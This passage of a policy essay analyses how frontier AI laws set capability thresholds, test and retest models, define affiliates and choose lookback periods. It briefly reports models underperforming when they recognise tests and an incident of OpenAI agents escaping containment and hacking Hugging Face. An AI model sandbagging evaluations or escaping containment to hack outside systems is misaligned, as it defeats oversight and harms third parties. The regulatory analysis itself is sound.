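Capability thresholds started as company policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compares the policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds capability thresholds in nine, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. California's SB 53 holds large developers to thresholds they set themselves, so a developer whose next model is about to cross a threshold can rewrite that threshold first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification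 within 30 days.

Companies sometimes rewrite these policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic substantially revised its original policy, which tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Companies can also leave some commitments out of the document they publish to show how they comply with the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company meets California and EU requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. California would probably struggle to enforce a threshold that appeared only in the older document.

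The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is somewhat tighter. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, but they still choose the tiers. A legislature could go further and hold each model to the thresholds in force when its training began, allowing the developer to tighten them during the run but not loosen them.

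Thresholds also need a fixed baseline, because many of them measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta's threshold is whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which depends on what else is available.

Suppose novices complete 10% of a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI, and each new model raises the figure by 8 percentage points. If the threshold is a gain of 20 points over a fixed baseline of 10%, the third model crosses it. If developers instead measure the gain over the best model already on the market, as Meta does, each model adds only 8 points and none crosses the threshold. Meta's approach has some logic, since a model that adds nothing to what is freely available adds little risk. But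 it lets a company use its last release to justify its next one, which a fixed baseline prevents.

### Testing the strongest version

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. A test score for the released version therefore depends on both what the model can do and how often it refuses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, advises testers to check whether a low score comes from refusals rather than a lack of ability. This check matters most when other people can get the weights, because they can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

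OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest capability settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). A law should use the same kind of test to decide whether a model is over the threshold, and test the safeguards separately to decide whether the developer has done enough. If safeguards could bring a model below the threshold, a developer could add a filter and leave the law's coverage without having to show that the filter works.

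The Forum points out that a benchmark may be uninformative for an early-stage model that hasn't been fine-tuned. A developer could test such a version, record a low score, and then finish training. The law should require developers to test the strongest version they have, whether or not they plan to release it, and to test the final version separately before release.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 5% of attempts, a test with a single attempt will usually miss this ability. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked will keep trying. Repeated attempts help much less with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks and fails for unclear reasons.

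A workable rule would require developers to put as much effort into eliciting a model's capabilities as a well-funded attacker would, and to record the settings, tools and number of attempts they used. It can't require "full" elicitation, because there is always another technique to try. Regulators could also compare this record with the settings behind the scores in the developer's launch announcement. A company that gave its model 64 attempts per problem on a coding benchmark but only one on the hacking test would have to explain the difference.

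The Forum describes a common shortcut in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it judged safe, and stops there if the new model scores consistently lower. This saves a lot of work, but a developer could abuse it by giving the older model better tools, or by accepting a slightly higher score each time and using each release as the baseline for the next. Both models should get the same tools and effort, and the older one should always be the last model that had a full assessment. New abilities such as operating a computer need separate tests, because the old benchmarks may not detect them.

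Models may also recognise that they are being tested and underperform, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Internal models and outside evaluators

A developer can release a weak model and use a much stronger one internally. If the threshold applies only at release, nobody has to assess the stronger model while the company's staff and software agents use it. This is a practical problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

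OpenAI's framework covers internal models by using two thresholds. A model above the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one above "Critical" needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that, based on tests of its unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. A law that applied only from release would not yet have covered Astra.

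"Cannot rule out" is also a useful standard of proof. A developer benefits from weak tests if a regulator has to show that its model has a dangerous ability, but not if the law presumes that the model is over the threshold until good tests rule this out. The presumption would cover some harmless models, because it is hard to prove that an ability is absent, especially in areas with few good tests. It should therefore apply only to models that already come close to the threshold on cheap automated tests.

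Several federal proposals would involve outside evaluators. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Licensing helps because a developer that can hire anyone may look for a lenient evaluator. It would help more if the official also assigned evaluators, or at least stopped developers from replacing one after a bad result. Evaluators also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and enough time to test it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate provisions on choosing external reviewers and on the timing and access of their reviews.

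Compute can still determine which models get tested. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a capable distilled model might never be evaluated. The bill lets the responsible cabinet secretary propose a new definition, but that is a slow way to deal with one model. The regulator should be able to require testing of an individual model below the compute threshold when public benchmarks or user reports suggest that it is unusually capable, much as the European Commission can designate individual models.

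### When to test again

A test result goes out of date as the model changes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that developers can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. So a law needs triggers for retesting, which can depend on how much the model has changed or how much time has passed.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment if a model had reached four times the effective compute of the last model to have one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so a model that uses the same number of operations as its predecessor, but performs as if it had used four times as many, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic used calendar time for the other improvements because it had no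 good way of measuring them. The first version, from 2023, had the same fourfold trigger but a three-month interval.

Its competitors began with similar numbers. OpenAI planned in its 2023 framework to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. They have since replaced these figures with descriptions:

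- OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its staff use them, changes in deployment that make an earlier assessment inapplicable, and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains.
- Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, calls for an assessment at a model's first external deployment and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
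- Anthropic replaced its old triggers with regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set an interval of three to six months for them.
- The EU Code of Practice lets signatories choose the trigger points for lighter tests, such as an amount of time or compute. They must update their report to the regulator if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

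A threshold described in words can cover changes that a numerical one misses, but the developer decides what counts as "material" or "substantial". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that OpenAI plans to rely on automated tests, with rigorous "deep dives" less often. This is a sensible use of expert staff, but it lets the company put off a deep dive by deciding that the automated tests found nothing new.

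The timeline below compares the triggers for a hypothetical developer that fully tests its model on 1 January. Each column shows what would happen if the law had only that trigger.

| Date | What changes | Fourfold effective compute | Every six months | Material change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The model gets tools that make it much better at hacking, with no new training | No test | Test on 1 July, four months late | Test, if the developer considers the tools material |
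| 1 April | Staff start using a new model with 3 times the original effective compute | No test | Test on 1 July, three months late | Test, if the rule covers internal use |
| 1 June | Further training brings the new model to 5 times | Test at once | Test on 1 July, one month late | Test, if the rule covers internal use |
| 1 August | Fine-tuning on virology adds 1% more compute | No test, since the next trigger is at 20 times | Test on 1 January, five months late | Test, if the developer notices the improvement |

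The large training run sets off the fourfold trigger at once, but the tools and the virology don't, and they could well be the most dangerous changes of the year. The six-month trigger eventually catches all of these changes, but possibly only after the developer has used the model for the purpose that caused concern. It can be too slow when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months, a little less than the fourfold trigger allows. If it grows a hundredfold a year, it quadruples in under four months and grows tenfold in six. A legislature that sets a fixed number of months therefore has to guess how fast models will improve.

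The guess already looks doubtful. Reason reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

A statute could require a full test when a model reaches four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model or after six months, whichever comes first, and let the regulator shorten the interval. It could also require a quick test whenever the developer gives a model new tools, greatly increases the compute per request, or fine-tunes it in a listed area such as virology. Only a full test should reset the six-month clock and the compute baseline. Otherwise, a developer could run a quick test at 3.9 times the baseline, reset it, and reach about 15 times the original baseline without a full test.

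### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that uses capability thresholds for an outright ban. It has little chance in the current Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) makes clear. But Casar wants a narrower bill next year banning AI that designs better AI. According to Reason, when an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the 2026 bill, so its wording may reappear.

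The bill's definition of superintelligence had already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, defined it as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also included a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their 23 September press release for the introduced bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity. Neither the press release nor Stan's (2026) account of the bill text, in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, mentions easy modification.

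The case for "easily be modified" is that without it, a developer could stop one easy step short of the threshold. It could skip the last round of fine-tuning, or release a model without the scaffold that makes it dangerous, and let customers add the missing part. American gun law has the same problem with kits and unfinished weapons, and it covers anything that "may readily be converted" to fire. A 2022 rule from the federal firearms agency lists factors for judging this, including the time, skill, equipment and money required, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025.

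The word "easily" needs similar limits for AI. A law could set a budget of, for example, 1% of the original training compute, or about $1 million for a run that cost $100 million. Outside evaluators would use that budget to try to bring the model over the threshold. This elicitation test would replace a vague prediction. Modification also gets cheaper as techniques improve, so a model could become illegal without being changed. Evaluators should therefore use the techniques available on the day of release, and retest later the models that the developer can still withdraw.

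The introduced bill also covers future systems by banning any with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason says the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it would close the internal-use gap because the ban covers internal deployment.

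Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' press release says that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI. The sponsors seem to intend at least part of this, since Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI. But Casar also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and the traits as reported don't make clear which systems it would ban. A coding assistant that writes a small part of a lab's training software automates some AI research. METR describes the usual company threshold as automating research at the level of a human expert, which is still imprecise but at least excludes less capable systems. A ban needs a level for each trait and a test for measuring it.

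The anti-circumvention provision has a similar problem. Under both of the sponsors' summaries, anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause would face penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Stan, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Without a definition of "circumvent", the penalties could cover lawful planning, such as cutting a run to 9 × 10^24 operations, as well as splitting a larger run between subsidiaries. Because people could go to prison, and because criminal penalties extend to reckless violations according to Reason, the bill should define circumvention and expressly exclude developers that stay below the threshold by actually using less compute.

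## Counting affiliates and measuring company size

When legal duties depend on each model's compute count or capability test results, developers have a reason to lower the count or delay the test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes removing that reason by regulating large companies instead of large models. Its sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

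They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, which was almost certainly below 10^26 operations but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also expect compute to get harder to define. If a covered model invents a more efficient architecture, and its developer uses that to train a new model below the threshold, two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether the new model counts.

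A law aimed at the company can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a developer letting a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm or running hundreds of small models together as a single powerful system. It can require regular reports on everything the company trains, stores or deploys, so the company gains nothing by describing a new model as a small update to an old one.

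Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would miss dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer to this. It would miss a small company's cheap distilled model, for example.

The main objection to a company threshold is that it just moves evasion from the model to the corporate structure, because a developer could divide its research spending among several companies. Proponents raise this objection themselves and point to existing legal remedies. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners ("piercing the veil"), and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law has an integrated enterprise test for treating several companies as one employer, and banking regulators have tests for common control. Proponents also expect bad-faith attempts to be obvious because there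 are so few frontier developers.

They are probably right that people would notice, but a regulator would still need a rule to apply. Veil piercing usually means proving in court, after something has gone wrong, that the owners misused the company, which makes it a poor way to decide who has to file a report this year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause needs an affiliate rule, which it currently lacks. With a good one, the trade looks worthwhile, because share registers, accounts and contracts are easier to check than training logs, and a definition of control doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve.

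### Dividing a developer into several companies

Suppose a group consists of three companies. Lab Co trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, Holdings owns the weights, and Sales Co earns $900 million a year selling access to the model and pays Lab Co $40 million. Without an aggregation rule, neither Lab Co nor Sales Co is a large frontier developer, because Lab Co has trained a frontier model but is far below California's revenue threshold of $500 million, while Sales Co is above the threshold but hasn't trained a model.

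SB 53 prevents this by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. New York does the same, and so does Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lab Co is therefore a large frontier developer and has to publish a risk framework.

SB 53's definitions don't specify whether payments between companies in the same group count toward the $500 million revenue threshold. In this example, the total is over the threshold either way. But a group that received $300 million from customers and moved another $250 million between its own companies would be over the threshold only if the internal payments counted. Counting only sales to outsiders, as consolidated accounts do, would be fairer and easier to check.

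The bigger problem is that the affiliate rule applies only to revenue. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, with no mention of affiliates. Sister companies that split a training run can therefore argue that neither is a frontier developer, which would make their revenue irrelevant. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. A drafter could close it by adding together all the compute that affiliates use on the same model or its predecessors. Compute used on unrelated models should stay separate, because otherwise the rule would treat two small models as one large one.

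The law should also treat a release by an affiliate as a release by the developer. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and defines deploying as making the model available to a "third party". If a sister company isn't a third party, the developer can give it the model without deploying it, and the sister company can then sell access without being a frontier developer.

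### How the laws define an affiliate

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". American securities regulations use similar wording but also define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. SB 53 doesn't define control, so a court might borrow the securities definition, but a developer could argue that control means owning most of the shares.

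The FRONTIER Act's wording looks like a shortened version of the same formula, but dropping the word "directly" changed its meaning. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an affiliate is an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with the other entity "through such intermediary". Read literally, this covers a parent company and a subsidiary it owns through a holding company, but not a subsidiary it owns directly, because there is no intermediary.

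A court would probably try to avoid that result, because it makes no sense to count a company's indirect subsidiaries but not its direct ones. Congress should still keep developers from arguing for it by inserting "directly or" before "through an intermediary." The bill's definitions section doesn't define control either.

S. 4825, the U.S. Senate bill that would tax AI companies in shares, uses ownership percentages to decide which companies to count together. To determine whether a company has more than $200 million in AI receipts, the bill adds up the receipts of all companies that section 52 of the tax code treats as a single employer. Under FindLaw's text of section 52, a parent and subsidiary form one group if the parent owns more than 50% of the subsidiary by either votes or share value, so a parent with 40% of the votes and 60% of the value qualifies. The section applies similar principles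 to partnerships.

The rule for sister companies is stricter. Five or fewer people (or estates or trusts) must own at least 80% of each company, and their matching holdings must total more than 50%. An owner with 70% of one company and 30% of the other has a matching holding of 30%.

The Supreme Court made the 80% test harder to meet in its 1982 *Vogel Fertilizer* decision. Arthur Vogel owned about 77% of a fertiliser company and had 87.5% of the votes in a popcorn company. An unrelated man owned the rest of the fertiliser company but had no shares in the popcorn company. The Court held that only people with shares in both companies count towards the 80%, so Vogel's 77% fell short and the two companies were not a group, even though he controlled both.

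Fixed percentages are also less simple than they look. Section 52 takes its definition from section 1563 but changes one of the percentages. The IRS's *controlled group rules of sections 52 and 1563* (2009), an email about a $15 million receipts test for small businesses, notes that section 1563 has a 50% test for sister companies. But laws that borrow the definition generally have to apply the 80% test as well. Bloomberg Tax's *The Challenges of Untangling the Tax Code's Related Party Rules* calls it "unsettlingly easy" to reach the wrong answer.

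### Four structures under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to four ways a developer might set up a company that earns revenue from its models.

| Structure | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, read literally | Section 52, as used in S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Counts | Counts only if another company stands between it and the parent | Counts |
| 49% joint venture | Counts if the developer controls it in practice and control includes that | As SB 53, but only through an intermediary | Doesn't count if the developer has 49% of both votes and value |
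| Exclusive contracts and shared staff, no shares | Counts only if a contract can amount to control | As SB 53, but only through an intermediary | Doesn't count |
| Former subsidiary sold to the same shareholders | Counts if one person or a coordinated group controls both | Unclear if the shareholders own both companies directly | Counts only if five or fewer people meet the 80% and 50% tests |

Whether SB 53 applies to the joint venture depends largely on who owns the other 51%. If one partner holds it, that partner controls the venture, but if 200 passive investors hold it, the developer with 49% will win almost every vote, and SB 53 could apply. The result under Section 52 is the same in both cases. However, tax law treats a company as owning shares that it has an option to buy, so a developer with 49% and an option on another 2% would exceed the ownership threshold.

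If a law counts either all of a joint venture's revenue or none of it, small changes in ownership become very valuable to a developer. A developer with $300 million of its own revenue and 49% of a venture that earns $450 million has a total of $300 million if the venture doesn't count and $750 million if it does. A law could instead count a developer's share of any venture in which it holds, for example, 20% or more. The developer's total would then be about $520 million, and moving from 51% to 49% would hardly change it.

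The former subsidiary shows how badly section 52 fits AI start-ups. Suppose three founders own 60% of a developer, many investors own the rest, and the developer sells its subsidiary to all its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The founders still control both companies, so SB 53 would probably treat them as affiliates if the founders act together. Under section 52, the companies are separate unless two other investors have very large stakes, because the founders' 60% is well short of the required 80%.

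Under S. 4825, a developer with $450 million in AI receipts could split into three companies with $150 million each, all below the bill's $200 million threshold. The bill bans AI companies from sharing officers or entering joint ventures with companies outside the industry, but the ban applies only to companies already over the threshold. The bill's definition of a data centre uses the broader "controls, is controlled by" formula. Using that formula for receipts too would be a simple improvement.

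If a listed company with thousands of shareholders spins off a subsidiary, none of these definitions is likely to count the two as affiliates. That is reasonable if they have separate boards and make their own decisions, because the original company has become smaller. It is much less reasonable if the same managers run both and the former subsidiary sells only the original company's models.

### Adding a test of practical control

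A test of practical control is based on who makes a company's decisions, regardless of who owns its shares. It could cover a 49% joint venture, a company controlled only through contracts, and a spin-off run by the same managers as its former parent. A regulator would look at who appoints the directors, who pays to train the models, who has exclusive rights to them, and whether the same people do the work at both companies.

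Such a test can still miss close ties between companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, the UK's competition regulator examined Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, its exclusive supply of compute and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. The regulator found a high degree of "material influence" but not de facto control. A company with similar contracts but no investment would be even harder to catch.

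Defining affiliates by material influence would catch too many companies. Many small labs rent all their compute from a cloud company that has also invested in them. If the cloud company counted as an affiliate, its revenue would make a 20-person lab a large frontier developer.

The contract-only company needs a different rule. The law could count all revenue from selling access to a developer's models, regardless of which company receives it. In the earlier example, Sales Co's $900 million would count toward Lab Co's total even if Sales Co were an independent reseller, and nobody would have to prove control. A cloud company's unrelated revenue would not count. Resellers that bundle a model with other products would have to estimate the model's share of the price, which would cause some disputes, but the developer's contracts could require resellers to provide those figures.

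Presumptions would make a practical test of control more predictable for companies linked by shares. The Federal Reserve uses them for bank ownership. The larger one company's voting stake in another, the fewer shared directors and business dealings it takes for the Fed to presume control. An AI law might presume control when a shareholder holds more than 50% of a company's votes or value, or more than 25% if the shareholder also supplies most of the company's compute or has exclusive rights to its models. The company could try to rebut the second presumption. Companies would still spend more on legal advice than under a fixed percentage, and some wouldn't know their status until the regulator decided.

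Regulators also need to know who owns which companies. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois requires large frontier developers to disclose their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own a company) and to update the filing every year or when ownership changes. But a developer that splits itself up to stay below the revenue threshold doesn't have to file. Every frontier developer should have to list its owners, the companies they control and its exclusive contracts, even if its revenue is small.

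The Atlantic Council, a think tank, goes further in its advice on AI exports, urging regulators to treat subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one unit. It also wants them to track key people with ties to restricted companies, because spyware founders often reappear at new firms. Tracking people makes less sense for a domestic size threshold. AI researchers often change jobs, so a shared former employer is weak evidence of control. Staff who work for two companies at the same time are much stronger evidence.

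### Requiring revenue and spending, or either one

A law must specify which companies to count together and which quantities to add up across them. The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For its very large tier, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A developer can avoid a tier by staying below either threshold, as with SB 1047's joint test of compute and cost.

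Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes an alternative test. It would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that the company had shared with members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. The framework itself has no affiliate rule, so a developer could avoid the spending test by dividing its research between two companies.

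In the table below, each hypothetical developer has had the same revenue and spending for three years, and all the revenue comes from AI.

| Developer | SB 53: large? | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26, revenue $10 million a year, spending $2 billion | No | Neither tier | Covered | Covered |
| Model above 10^26, revenue $1.5 billion, spending $5 billion | Yes | Large only | Covered | Covered |
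| Model above 10^26, revenue $600 million, spending $300 million | Yes | Neither tier | Covered | Not covered |
| All models below 10^25, revenue $800 million, spending $3 billion | No | Neither tier | Not covered | Covered |

The developer with $10 million in annual revenue spends $6 billion over three years but earns only $30 million, so the FRONTIER Act puts it in neither tier, even if it has one of the most capable models in the world.

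The joint test has a bigger effect on the very large tier, where developers face reviews by licensed outside organisations. The developer with $1.5 billion in annual revenue spends $15 billion over three years, well above the bill's $10 billion threshold. But its revenue over the same period is only $4.5 billion, so it avoids those reviews. It would still need the annual compliance audit that applies to the large tier.

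There is a case for requiring both figures, because a test based on total revenue alone would treat a supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue as a leading AI developer if it trained one frontier model. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used revenue alone for its large tier, with a threshold of $500 million a year.

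Anthropic avoids the supermarket problem by counting only revenue from AI, but companies could then relabel their revenue. A search company that uses AI to rank results could attribute almost any share of its advertising revenue to AI. Spending is easier to define, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines it well by counting costs paid or incurred for AI development, training, security and evaluation, however the company treats them for accounting or tax. A developer therefore can't lower the total by recording chips as a long-term investment instead of a current cost. The definition would still need a rule for dividing the cost of chips used for both training and serving customers.

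An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, also used alternative tests, with thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in either research or capital expenditure. Keeping capital expenditure would have made the 2026 framework clearer, since developers spend so much on data centres.

Changing "and" to "or" only in the size test would still leave out the developer whose models are all below 10^25. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all first require a model above a compute threshold, so even spending $3 billion a year isn't enough. Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause covers this developer. A legislature that wanted to keep the compute threshold could also cover developers with very high spending, even if none of their models exceed it.

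A weak affiliate definition also does more harm when a company must meet both a spending and a revenue threshold to count as large. Suppose a parent company spends $3 billion on training over three years and its directly owned subsidiary earns $2 billion selling the model. On a literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, the two aren't affiliates. The parent meets only the spending threshold and the subsidiary only the revenue threshold, so neither counts as large. If meeting either threshold were enough, the parent would count as large based on its own spending.

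## Choosing a lookback period

Legislators who set a revenue or spending threshold also have to decide which months count. A developer can meet the FRONTIER Act's 36-month test more than a year before it meets SB 53's calendar-year test. Both tests use a lookback period to measure a company's size. Other rules use one to add several deals together, to undo old transfers, or to presume that two events belong to one plan because they happened close together. A length that works for one of these purposes can be badly wrong for another.

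### Four uses of past time

Measuring a company's size is the simplest use of a lookback period, because it doesn't involve suspecting the company of evasion. Ordinary sales or spending are added up, and the only question is which period best represents the company's size. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, is a strict example. One of its tests requires EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, so a company that falls below that amount in any of those years does not meet the test.

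The EU Merger Regulation uses a lookback period to add deals together. Large mergers need the European Commission's approval, and when a buyer takes over part of a company, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. A seller could therefore avoid review by selling a business in parts. Article 5(2) prevents this by treating two or more such deals between the same parties within two years as one merger, dated to the last deal. Suppose a large company buys three parts of a rival, each with €100 million of EU turnover, and the relevant threshold is €250 million. If all three deals happen within two years, the total is €300 million and the Commission reviews them together. If the third comes 25 months after the first, the first no longer counts and the total is €200 million, which is below the threshold.

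American bankruptcy law reverses certain transfers made before a company files for bankruptcy. The lookback period is 90 days for payments that gave one creditor more than its share while the company was insolvent, or one year if that creditor was an insider, such as a director or an affiliate. It is two years for transfers that the company made to cheat its creditors, or made while insolvent for much less than the property was worth.

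Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, has a much longer lookback period. When someone in a nursing home applies for help with the cost, Medicaid counts any gifts they made in the previous 60 months. The gifts remain valid, but they delay the help. If nursing homes in the state cost $10,000 a month on average, an applicant who gave away $100,000 waits ten months.

Section 355(e) of the US tax code treats timing as evidence of a plan. A parent company can normally hand a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders without paying tax. But if this spin-off is part of a plan for someone to acquire 50% or more of either company, it looks more like a sale, and the parent owes tax on the subsidiary's gain in value. Plans are hard to prove, so the law presumes one when the acquisition happens within two years before or after the spin-off, unless the company shows otherwise.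 (Section 7874, on companies that move abroad, uses the same four years but gives the company no chance to rebut.)

One AI law could include all four. It could total a developer's revenue over three years, and add together the training that two companies did on the same weights within two years. It could ignore a developer's transfer of a model to a sister company if it happened in the year before a threshold took effect. And if a developer sold a subsidiary and bought exclusive rights to its models 18 months later, the law could presume that the developer had planned both deals from the start.

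### Measuring a developer over one year or three

Anthropic's accounts are a good test of different lookback periods because the company has grown so fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.163 billion. Fortune (2026) reported $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, which leaves $376 million for the first.

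The table shows when five revenue tests would first have applied to Anthropic, assuming each was already law and the company had trained a frontier model. The $1.5 billion test has the same yearly average as the $500 million tests.

| Revenue test | Total that meets it | First applies |
|---|---|---|
| Over $500 million in the preceding 12 months, checked monthly | At least $665 million, to March 2025 | 1 April 2025 at the latest |
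| Over $1.5 billion in the preceding 36 months, checked monthly | $1.59 billion, to June 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Over $500 million in the preceding calendar year (SB 53) | $4.585 billion, for 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Over $5 billion in the preceding 36 months, checked monthly (FRONTIER Act, very large tier) | $5.012 billion, to December 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Over $5 billion in the preceding 12 months, checked monthly | Over $5 billion, to January 2026 | 1 February 2026 |

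Two of the figures are partly estimates. The $665 million assumes that revenue didn't fall during 2024, and the last row assumes that January 2026 accounted for at least $540 million of that quarter's $4.73 billion.

If both use the same yearly average, the 12-month test applies about three months before the 36-month one. SB 53's test also covers 12 months, but it applies later than either because revenue is checked only once a year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue passed $500 million in the spring, but SB 53's test would not have applied until January 2026. For a company growing this fast, how often revenue is checked matters more than the length of the period.

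Anthropic would meet the two $5 billion tests only a month apart, because 91% of its revenue for the three years came in the third. When the dollar threshold is the same, a longer period can only bring a company in sooner, because it adds older revenue. Requiring a company to meet the threshold in every year brings it in later. If California required more than $500 million in each of the three preceding calendar years, following the Digital Markets Act's approach, Anthropic could not qualify before 1 January 2028.

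The very large tier also requires at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same 36 months. Anthropic's operating costs for 2023 to 2025 were about $15 billion, excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement, but that figure includes serving customers and marketing, which don't count under the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of compute in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Those two half-years total $7.13 billion, and the half-year between them, the 18 months before, and three years of research salaries would very probably supply the other $2.87 billion. So Anthropic would have entered the tier between 1 January and 1 July 2026.

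Anthropic would have entered the large tier, which requires $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending, probably during 2024. The bill would therefore have covered Anthropic at least a year before California's revenue test did. Most of that difference comes from the low revenue figure, but the 36-month lookback also contributes because it lets a developer's early spending accumulate.

Averaging users over a lookback period delays the point at which a growing product meets a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would require developers whose products minors may use to publish the rules that govern their models' behaviour once they have averaged 25 million monthly American users over the preceding twelve months. Suppose a new chatbot gains 5 million American users every month. It has 25 million in its fifth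 month, but its twelve-month average doesn't reach 25 million until the eleventh, when it has 55 million. Averaging is a sensible way to ignore a brief spike after a feature goes viral, but a three-month average would be enough for that and would cover this chatbot in its sixth month.

### What it costs to wait

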